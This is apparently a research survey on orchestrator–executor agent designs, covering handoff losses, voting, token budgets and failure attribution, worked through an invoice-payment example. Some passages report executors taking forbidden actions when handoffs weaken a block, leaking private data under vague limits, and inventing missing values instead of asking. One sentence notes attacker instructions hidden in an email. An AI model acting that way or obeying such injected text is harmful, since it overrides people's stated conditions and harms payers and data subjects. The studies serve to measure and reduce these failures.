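With seven executors, as in the main experiment, H is zero when the orchestrator is certain and about 2.8 when all seven are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues fitted this curve to how H changes over time:

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

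The first term is a swing in uncertainty that shrinks as the task becomes clearer. The second grows as executors' outputs accumulate in the orchestrator's context. The curve fitted all six models well, but it has six adjustable parameters and the researchers fitted it over a window of six steps, so a good fit was likely whatever the cause. Low entropy also doesn't show that the orchestrator chose correctly, since it can assign a high probability to a wrong choice.

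Replacing the executors' outputs with clean, correct evidence reduced the size of the swing, A, from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty therefore came from what the executors sent back, so it is hard to say that the fault lies mainly with the orchestrator.

The study also found what it calls a "reasoning trap", in which models that reason at length make worse orchestrators. Lowering GPT-5's reasoning effort from high to low raised the share of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2% and cut token use by about 69%. The study suggests that the model's own reasoning crowds out the instructions and the executors' results.

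*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The orchestrator sent work to executors for web search, programming and reading files. On 165 GAIA questions, a system of 8-billion-parameter models scored 12.7% without explicit reasoning and 23.0% when the orchestrator reasoned before acting. The second score equalled that of a single agent four times the size, with the same tools and reasoning turned on. In one case, the orchestrator without reasoning called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it found the answer in one web search.

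The tie with the larger model is weaker evidence for splitting than it looks, because an 8-billion-parameter single agent with tools and reasoning scored 21.8%, answering only two fewer questions correctly than the split system. Without reasoning, the single agent scored 15.2% and the split system 12.7%. When the orchestrator reasoned, the size of the executors made almost no difference. The split system scored 23.0% with executors of 1.7 or 8 billion parameters and 23.6% with executors of 32 billion. Most of the gain on GAIA came from reasoning and access to tools.

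The split system had a much larger lead on competition mathematics, where it scored 55.0% and the small single agent scored 40.0%. The system made no tool calls on those problems, so the lead can't have come from the executors. It may have come from the structured memory, a short record of the task so far that the orchestrator read at each turn instead of the full history. Removing this memory cut the score to 36.7%. The memory might also explain why reasoning helped here and hurt in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where every executor's output stayed in the orchestrator's context, but neither study tested this explanation.

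*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026) compared a single agent, a planner and executor with shared memory, and a three-part system with a fully separate planner, executor and memory. The tests used the older GPT-4o and only 15 tasks per configuration. All three designs finished every task, and the single agent's work scored highest for quality. As the number of distractors rose from 6 to 25, the single agent's running time grew 3.2-fold and the three-part system's only 1.4-fold, but the single agent was still faster with 25 distractors (231 seconds against 260).

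### What a handoff should contain

An executor without access to the earlier conversation has only the information in the handoff. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running computer simulations, the execution agent gets the simulation plan but not the original problem, so every step in the plan has to make sense by itself. The payment executor would need the amount, currency, date and account number, any condition that should stop the payment, the number of attempts it may make, and the format for its report.

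The executor should return a typed result, which puts each piece of information in a named field. One field holds an error class, a label from a fixed list of kinds of failure. If the executor can't schedule a payment, a few lines of code can use this label to try again after a timeout, ask a person about an invalid account number, or mark the step complete if someone has already paid. If the executor returned only the sentence "I couldn't schedule the payment", a model would have to guess which of these had happened.

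The result should also give the source of each value. An account number from the company's supplier record is more trustworthy than one from an attachment that anyone could have sent, but the two look the same once an executor has copied them into a summary. Knowing the source also lets the orchestrator check the value.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends typed handoffs because a program can check that every required field is present, whereas free text leaves the ways of failing "essentially unconstrained". But checking that an account number is present doesn't show that it is correct. A fixed form also has no place for information that its designer didn't expect.

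### How facts get lost

Suppose the supplier's email says, "We have changed banks. Please phone us to confirm the new details before you pay." The attached invoice comes from an old template and still shows the old account. The first executor finds the email and returns the attachment. The second returns the amount, the due date and the account number. The third confirms that the number matches the supplier record. The payment then goes to an account the supplier no longer uses, although every executor did what its step required.

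The request to phone first is especially easy to lose, because it limits how the other facts may be used. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such limits, in phrases like "for the coordinator only", survived in summaries of 36 invented workplace scenarios. A judge model scored each limit and each ordinary fact from 0 (missing) to 1 (fully preserved). With GPT-5-mini and no strict cap on summary length, limits averaged 0.95 and facts 0.99. With a strict 25-word cap, limits fell to 0.69 but facts stayed above 0.99. Two other models lost even more of the limits.

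Vague limits did little good even when the handoff preserved them. GPT-5-mini disclosed the private information in 35 of 48 cases when instructed to "use discretion", and in 2 of 48 when instructed not to disclose it. A typed field listing who could see each fact reduced the number to zero. Reversing the field's contents led to leaks in 44 of 48 cases. The correct fields came from the researchers' answer key, but a real system would have to fill them in itself and would make some errors. With 30% of the labels wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 cases.

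A handoff can also mention a condition without making clear that the executor must meet it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the executor asks to send the document. In the invoice task, "phone before paying" might become "the supplier mentions a change of bank".

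Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials in which a reviewer had correctly identified something that should block an action. Handoffs that stated the block directly always preserved it. When the handoff left the problem for someone else to handle later, the block lost its force in 76.7% of trials and the executor chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2% of the blocks but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9%), so counting only forbidden actions can miss handoffs that weakened a block.

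The researchers then repaired damaged handoffs by adding four fields: a stop label, the condition to meet, the person responsible and what to do in the meantime. For the invoice, these could be:

```
stop: do not schedule the payment
until: the supplier confirms its account by phone
owner: accounts payable
meanwhile: hold the invoice and tell the requester
```

Adding all four reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The stop label seems to matter most. In a separate test, adding it alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the condition left them at 73.4%. These rates don't show how often handoffs fail in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the situations to put pressure on the block. They also told the executor to treat a clear block as binding and a caveat as optional, which partly explains why the stop label worked so well. Telling the executor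 to check for authorisation, without repairing the handoff, reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%.

### When two executors each have half the evidence

A component can detect some problems only if it has seen two documents. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the files for 11 legal review tasks, such as two different revenue figures for the same company and year. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 under three conditions, with similar spending in each. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read the documents itself or delegate to workers. In the third, the lead had to delegate all the reading, and each worker got its own share of the documents.

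| Condition | Agents read both figures | Final report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Optional delegation | 62.8% | 24.2% |
| Required delegation | 68.7% | 13.2% |

With required delegation, the agents found more of the evidence but made less use of it. The workers together read both figures in 301 cases but reported both to the lead in only 106 of them (35.2%). A worker that sees only one revenue figure has no reason to think it important. When the same worker had read both figures, the agents flagged 34.2% of conflicts, compared with 22.5% for the single agent on the same cases. When the figures had gone to different workers, they flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent.

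All three models did best when delegation was optional, but not always because of the delegation. The two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and for each model the workers reported both figures in only one of 146 cases. Claude Haiku always delegated, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% to 30.1%. Required delegation combined several restrictions, so the experiment can't show whether the main problem was dividing the documents or preventing the lead from reading them. The smaller differences may also be due to chance, because there were only 11 tasks with two runs of each.

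Typed results from separate executors are enough for the orchestrator to handle a conflict that the designer expects, such as a mismatch between the two account numbers that the invoice plan compares. For unexpected conflicts, one component has to see both sources, preferably the originals, because *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found losses at handoffs with all six models it tested, and most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. In the invoice task, an orchestrator that read the supplier's email could catch the note about the bank, but it would also be exposed to any instruction that an attacker had hidden there.

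## Whether splitting an agent makes it succeed more often

If every handoff can lose information, a split agent has to make up for those losses elsewhere to succeed more often than a single agent. It might do so by checking the work between steps, or by giving each component less to read and so reducing mistakes. Some arithmetic helps separate these two effects.

### Checks, handoffs and long tasks

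Suppose a task has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the agent succeeds 0.98⁵⁰ of the time, or about 36%.

Now divide the task into ten stages of five steps, with a check at the end of each stage. The agent gets through a stage correctly at the first attempt with probability 0.98⁵, or 0.9039. Suppose that the check catches 90% of bad results, never rejects a good one and allows one retry, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Each stage then succeeds with probability

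0.9039 + 0.0961 × 0.9 × 0.9039 = 0.9821

and all ten succeed 83% of the time.

A single agent would also reach 83%, without being split, if it tested its work after every five steps and redid any stage that failed. Giving each stage its own executor adds ten handoffs, and a check on the result will often fail to reveal that the executor never received a fact it needed. If each handoff has a 3% chance of an undetected loss of something essential, success falls to 62%. At about 8%, success is back to 36%, which cancels the gain from checking. A split agent with 3% losses and no checks succeeds only 27% of the time, less often than a single agent without checks.

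Splitting by itself can raise the success rate only if it makes the steps more reliable. Raising each step's reliability from 98% to 99% would lift the 50-step task's success rate from 36% to 61% without any checks, or to 45% after losses of 3% per handoff. Experiments are needed to show whether a narrower view improves an executor's work that much.

It is reasonable to assume that errors are independent in some mechanical work. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models received an explicit algorithm for a long puzzle, and their accuracy fell with length much as it would if small random errors accumulated. Other errors are likely to repeat on a retry, as when an agent misreads a blurred account number. Some steps also can't be retried, such as a payment that has already gone to the wrong account.

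### One step per agent, with a vote

The most extreme split so far gives every step its own agent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. The researchers' system, MAKER, solved it with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning.

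Each agent in MAKER gets the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position. Several agents answer the same question, and code accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. If an agent is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

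The chance of finishing s steps without an error is this number to the power s. With p at 99% and a million steps, a lead of three votes would succeed 34% of the time and a lead of four 99%. GPT-4.1 mini made on the order of one error per thousand steps, so a lead of three was enough. The code also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were wrong more often and tended to be wrong on the same steps.

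Meyerson and colleagues call this a "multi-agent advantage", but the puzzle suits the method unusually well. Every prompt included the strategy, so the agents had no planning to do. The next agent needs to know only the position of the disks, so no necessary information was lost in the handoffs. Code could count the votes because two correct answers are identical, whereas two good emails to a supplier, for example, would differ.

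Their cost formula also gives little reason to go all the way to one step per agent. If each agent handles m steps and all m must match before two votes agree, the expected cost is roughly proportional to

s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹ (2p − 1))

If agents get each step right 98% of the time, giving each agent five steps costs about 8% more than giving it one. Giving each agent a thousand steps would cost hundreds of millions of times more, because two agents would almost never produce the same sequence. The formula is therefore a strong argument against long stretches without a check, but it gives little reason to prefer single steps to short stages.

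Voting can also lower accuracy. *LEAD* (2026) applied it to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of checkers swap sides. Most steps had almost no errors, but in the larger puzzles OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps. They also kept making the same mistakes. If an agent is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time. The hard steps often differed between models, so mixing models might help where more votes from the same model would not.

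### What Anthropic and Cognition recommend

In June 2025, two AI companies published apparently opposite advice a day apart. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research, sends subagents to search in parallel and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

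Anthropic's single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so splitting multiplied token use by nearly four. Anthropic says that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% improvement therefore doesn't show that a split agent beats a single agent with the same token budget. Anthropic argues that a single agent could not use such a budget, because the text would exceed one context window. That is plausible for a search through hundreds of companies, but it is no reason to split a task that fits comfortably in one context window.

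In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025), whose company, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin, recommended using a single agent by default, with another model to compress the history when it grows too long. He imagines two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One draws a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Yan explains that "actions carry implicit decisions". Sending both subagents the full request would not solve the problem, because each still has to make choices that the request doesn't cover, and neither can see what the other has chosen.

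In 2024, developers often split code editing between a large model that described a change and a small model that rewrote the file. The small model would misinterpret slight ambiguities in the description, and by 2025 coding tools more commonly used one model for both steps.

The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic's subagents only read, and its post lists most coding as a poor fit for multi-agent systems, along with any work in which the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. Yan's main objection was to several agents writing at once. For the invoice, both positions would allow one executor to search the email while another searched a shared folder, but neither would support two executors arranging the payment.

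Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that Cognition was running some multi-agent systems successfully, as long as only one agent made changes and the others advised. In one, a second agent reviews the code Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Yan says the reviewer does best when it has seen none of Devin's earlier work, because it has far less text to read and has to question choices Devin took for granted. He gives no figures for a reviewer that shares Devin's context, so the size of this benefit is unclear. Still, it is a reason to put the check in a separate component, and the arithmetic alone does not provide one.

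Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large job among child agents. Early managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having little context about the code, and they wrote as if the child agents had the same context they did. Yan still considers free-form networks of agents "mostly a distraction".

### Equal token budgets

To find out whether splitting an agent helps more than just giving it extra tokens, researchers have to give both designs the same token budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five split designs on four models, using questions that require several linked facts. Each design had the same budget of reasoning tokens, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. None of the systems had tools. The design closest to a planner with executors had a planner, a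 series of workers that each took one step, and a final model that combined their results.

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the planner design 37.9%. At 10,000 tokens, the scores were 42.6% and 38.7%. The planner design did better only at 100 tokens (36.4% against 29.0%), which is too few for useful reasoning. Debate, in which two models answer and then criticise each other, was the strongest split design overall and scored about the same as the single agent at the higher limits. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate led by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which removed much of that lead.

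Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can see and M is a message that another agent writes from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. The theorem assumes a perfect reader, though, and a real model may find the answer more easily in a short summary than in a long and messy history. It also covers only messages written from C. An executor that searches the web brings in new text, so the theorem doesn't settle the matter for agents with tools.

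The researchers tested the effect of a cluttered context directly. When they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the planner design did better than the single agent. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent still did better, but by a smaller margin than before. An agent's history of old search results is much more like the irrelevant sentences than the random tokens, which counts against the idea that a cluttered context is enough reason to split an agent.

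Some of the split system's failures look like information lost in a handoff. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 124 questions right that the planner design got wrong, and the planner design got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of the 124, the planner design had reached the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of the final response. It had also written about twice as much reasoning as the single agent, which stopped well short of the limit.

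### Results from 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison, this time with tools. (This is a different group from the one that built LLMCompiler.) They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of them on two more. Each model ran in five architectures, which made 260 configurations: a single agent; independent agents whose answers a program joined together; an orchestrator with subagents; agents that debated; and a hybrid, in which the subagents had an orchestrator but could also exchange messages. The prompts, tools and reasoning budgets were the same throughout. The table compares the single agent with the orchestrator and its subagents, which is the multi-agent architecture closest to the split agents in this report.

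| Benchmark | Number of tools | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 7 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
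| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The worst result was a 70.0% fall, for independent agents on PlanCraft. Debate did somewhat better than the orchestrator on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all multi-agent architectures and benchmarks was −0.3%.

The logs show why the results on Finance Agent and PlanCraft differed so much. For a question about a merger, one subagent could read the news and regulatory reports, another could read the company's filings and a third could examine the effect on its operations, all without waiting for one another. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. The orchestrator split this job among three subagents, but only the third did necessary work. The first researched the recipe, which can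 be looked up instantly, and the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Messages between agents also left fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. The systems had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. A single agent took 7.2 turns and the orchestrated system took 27.7, so the average reasoning per turn fell from about 670 tokens to about 170. In a sequential task like PlanCraft, where every step changes the situation for the next, agents used most of those tokens to track the current state.

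Kim and colleagues describe a penalty on tasks with many tools and explain it the same way, saying that agents with little budget left cannot work out how to use the tools. Their results give this little support. Workbench has by far the most tools, and splitting made little difference there except with independent agents, which did 11% worse. Orchestration hurt performance most on benchmarks with two and four tools. The statistical evidence for the penalty is a negative coefficient on efficiency multiplied by the number of tools. The single agent is the most efficient design by their measure, so the coefficient seems to count against the single agent, rather than the split, when there are many tools.

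The study's best-known finding is that coordination stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This makes sense because there are fewer failures left to fix, but the exact threshold is uncertain. It comes from dividing one regression coefficient by another, and the first, the general effect of adding agents, is not statistically different from zero. Orchestration also brought almost no gain on BrowseComp-Plus and a clear loss on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below 45%. When the researchers accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark, the regression term for this ceiling was no longer significant. The single agent's own score remained significant, but its positive coefficient mostly shows that models which do well alone also do well in groups.

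The study also used the tokens in the logs to measure how errors spread. With the single agent set at 1, error amplification was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with an orchestrator. Failure rates differed much less. Averaged over the benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, orchestrated systems 53.7% and independent agents 63.0%. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. The failure rates still fit the arithmetic above, since agents without a check on their work did worst, and split systems with an orchestrator that checked results did only about as well as a single agent.

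The regression predicts success only modestly, with an R² of 0.373 on configurations it hadn't seen, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents alone give 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The regression is better at choosing between designs, and picked the best of the five architectures in 87% of the unseen configurations, although these came from the same six benchmarks. For a new kind of task, whether the parts can proceed separately is probably a better guide than the regression.

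### How much work to give each executor

Kim and colleagues kept the tools the same across architectures, so they did not test executors that each hold only a few. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) came closer. Its agents worked out the value added tax (VAT) on domestic and cross-border sales, which takes five decisions. They had to classify the product, determine which country's tax applies, look up the rate, check for exemptions and decide whether the customer, instead of the supplier, must account for the tax. A code orchestrator assigned these decisions to one, two, three or five workers, giving each only the tools and information for its part. A separate agent made all five decisions without an orchestrator.

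Santos also tested the effect of one false decision that looked valid. He replaced a worker's record with one in the correct format that cited a plausible but wrong tax rule. The last column of the table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Accuracy with one false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no orchestrator | 75.5% | 11,899 | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 40.5% |
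| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 31.0% |

The location of the errors suggests why the middle settings did best. When one worker made all five decisions, 23 of its 56 failures began with the wrong country. With two workers, the first handled only the product and the country, and no failures began there. With five workers, 39 of 46 failures began at the last decision, where a worker had to reconcile four records that it hadn't produced. Narrowing each worker's task made the early steps more reliable, as the argument for splitting predicts, but splitting the work further moved the errors to the step that combined the results.

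The 4,400 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 40 cases, each repeated five times in every condition, and none of Santos's four planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. One of these comparisons gave the single agent a longer prompt, with worked examples and room for notes, so that it used about as many tokens as the two-worker design. It scored 76.5%, which is 6.5 points below the two-worker design, with a 95% interval from 16.5 points below to 2.5 points above. Santos concludes, by a rule he set beforehand, that a larger prompt budget could explain the advantage of splitting. The extra tokens raised the single agent's score by only one point, which makes that explanation less likely, but he estimates that confirming effects of this size would take about 90 cases.

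When Santos made a tool fail temporarily or a worker time out, every design recovered by retrying. The single worker reached 88.0% after a forced timeout, the highest score in the experiment, while using 2.9 times its normal number of tokens. Santos attributes the high score to extra attempts at the whole job, with a program rejecting any that broke the validation rules. He had not planned to test for this effect, but if it holds up, checking and retrying improved accuracy more than narrow workers did.

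The false record did far more damage, especially when the work was divided among several workers. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker and by 46 to 48.5 points with two or more. The validation program checked each record's format and its consistency with the cited rule, so the false record usually passed, and later workers treated it as fact. The orchestrated designs eventually replaced the record in about 78% of cases, but often with another wrong one or after later workers had already used it. The single agent's smaller loss is partly an artefact, because Santos inserted the false record after the agent had finished its other decisions. The comparison between one worker and several doesn't have this problem.

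### Whether stronger models still benefit

If a split mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, it should help less as models improve. For example, LLMCompiler's fixed plans raised LLaMA-2's accuracy but barely changed GPT-4 Turbo's. The ceiling Kim and colleagues propose would also reduce the benefit on any fixed set of tasks as models improve. On the five-step invoice task, an agent with 98% reliability per step would already succeed 90% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

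More direct tests give less clear results. Tran and Kiela compared several versions of Gemini with no limit on reasoning. Both designs improved with the stronger models, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead of the planner design. The regression on the 260 configurations showed no significant link between a model's general ability and how much it lost from inefficient coordination. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents debated. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

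Stronger models may also be better at working together. Yan credits much of Cognition's change of mind to models that can recognise their own limits and summarise their context for others. Cognition had tried letting its fast, cheap model SWE-1.5 consult the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on difficult problems, but this worked poorly because SWE-1.5 was often unable to judge when to ask for help or what to ask. Yan reports real gains on the hardest problems when Claude and GPT models of similar strength consulted each other, but gives no numbers.

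Among newer models, the benefit seems to depend on the model as well as the task. In the legal review experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, delegation clearly helped only Claude Haiku 5.5.

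## Finding the part that failed and recovering

Some runs fail whatever the design, and someone then has to work out what went wrong. Splitting the agent should make this easier, because each component has one job and leaves its own record. Recovery should also take less work, because an orchestrator can redo one part and keep the rest. Both advantages depend on knowing where the failure started, which is hard for people and models alike.

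### Where failures start

A failure in a split agent can start in any of six places:

| Where it starts | Example from the invoice task |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan | The plan schedules the payment without comparing the bank accounts |
| Wrong dispatch | The orchestrator sends the supplier lookup to the executor that can only search email |
| Lost or false handoff | The summary of the attachment omits that the amount is in euros |
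| Wrong tool call | The executor enters the invoice number as the amount |
| Tool fault | The payment system is down |
| Missed check | The orchestrator accepts "payment scheduled" without looking for the payment |

One kind of failure can easily look like another in a log. If the summary handed to the payment executor omits the currency, the executor may fill in dollars, and a developer will find what looks like a wrong tool call. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, cites tests in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing details instead of asking. Retraining the executor would not fix the faulty handoff.

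The best-known classification of these failures comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025), who studied logs from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. According to a summary by Albayaydh and colleagues, about 42% of the failures were specification and system design problems, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% were misalignment between agents, such as lost context, and the remaining 21% were problems with checking the work or ending it at the right time. Misalignment corresponds roughly to bad handoffs. But the 42% combines mistakes in the plan with mistakes by the developer who set up the system, so we can't tell from it how often a planner was at fault. The classification also has no separate group for tool faults.

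The synthesis has six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination, safety and benchmark validity. Tools get more attention here, but the clusters group failures by kind, not by where they start. For example, an agent that loses track of a long task might have a bad plan, a cluttered context or an orchestrator that didn't detect the lack of progress.

Wrong plans may be especially harmful. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 runs in which Liu and colleagues found that a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

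### Naming the component and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a test of how well automated methods find the cause of a failure. (They are not the group that ran the legal review experiment.) They collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each run. The decisive error is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have led to success. The best automated methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

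Failures were hard to attribute partly because the logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this alone makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. They recorded the full inputs and outputs for 220 failed runs of three systems, one of them Magentic-One. With the full records, a model named the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time, compared with 54% and 17% with outputs only. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspected step raised the step figure to 33%. A developer who splits an agent should therefore save everything each component reads.

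Better methods have since raised the scores. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved a correct table at step 12, overlooked a film in it at step 16, and answered five instead of six at step 19. The graph links the three steps, and comparing the table with step 16 shows that the mistake was made there.

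The table below compares this method with simply giving the whole log to the same model, GLM-5.2, in one prompt.

| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | One prompt | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | One prompt | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On the original test, the single prompt located the error to within three steps 68.5% of the time, almost as often as DeFA (71.7%). The single prompt may be good enough for a developer who will read that part of the log anyway.

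Scores on the newer test, *Who&When Pro*, are much higher because of how it was built. It replays a successful run up to some point and then injects an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test includes only errors that turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known for certain. But an injected error is probably easier to spot than the cause of a messy natural failure. A method's score on the original test is therefore a better guide to how it would do on a company's own logs.

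Many failures have no decisive error. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs by agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. They found a step that made the goal impossible to reach in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible, often by transferring the customer to a human. The convention is to label the point where the agent gave up, so on their data a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time without examining the run. Their agents were weak, succeeding in 64 of 660 runs, and stronger ones might give up less often. Still, an attribution score means little unless it is compared with that rule.

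Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. Suppose an executor copies the wrong account number from the attachment, and the comparison step misses the error. The copying is the decisive error under the Who&When definition. Chen and colleagues would blame the comparison, because it could still have stopped the payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises blaming the first upstream failure that the log supports, which here is the copying. A developer could sensibly fix either step. *DoVer* (2025) adds that when an agent makes several attempts in one run, each attempt can contain a separate error. Even trained annotators working from full records agreed only moderately well at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

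Figures for how often each component fails therefore need careful reading. Chen and colleagues found that components acting on the outside world, such as web browsers and code editors, caused roughly half of the failures or more, and planners and orchestrators caused 18–29%. Zhu and colleagues had put the orchestrator's share at 67.7%. Blaming components for missed checks should, if anything, raise the orchestrator's share, so the definition doesn't explain the gap. The two groups studied different systems, and a developer with another system should probably count that system's own failures.

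Planning errors are also the hardest to trace. In Magentic-One, the model found 8% of the decisive errors that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third, probably because a bad plan causes failures many steps later.

Little evidence suggests that splitting an agent makes its failures easier to locate. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs from its test because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", and uses harder multi-agent runs with planted errors. On the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected, the model found the right step about equally often in a single agent for software repair (29.6%) and in the two multi-agent systems (30.6% and 30.8%).

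An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that feedback from a small model trained to trace failures improved existing multi-agent systems by 4.8–14.2%. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a program that writes reusable instructions for an agent, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the program ran without the diagnoses.

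### Retry, repair, replan or abandon

While a task is still running, the orchestrator has to choose one of four next moves, but it doesn't have to determine which part failed.

| Response | What the orchestrator does | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Runs the same step again | The fault will probably pass, and running the step twice does no harm | The email search times out |
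| Repair | Changes the failed part of the plan and keeps the rest | The step cannot work as written, but another step can supply the same result | The supplier database is offline, so an executor reads the account from the signed contract |
| Replan | Asks for a new plan for the rest of the task | Several later steps rely on something that has turned out to be false | Another company now handles the supplier's billing |
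| Abandon | Stops and reports what is done, not done and uncertain | No permitted action can reach the goal, or the budget has run out | Nobody at the supplier can confirm the new account |

A retry usually takes less work than other ways to recover, so it makes sense to consider it first. But it makes sense to skip the retry if the same error will recur. For example, a payment system that rejects an account number as invalid will reject it again.

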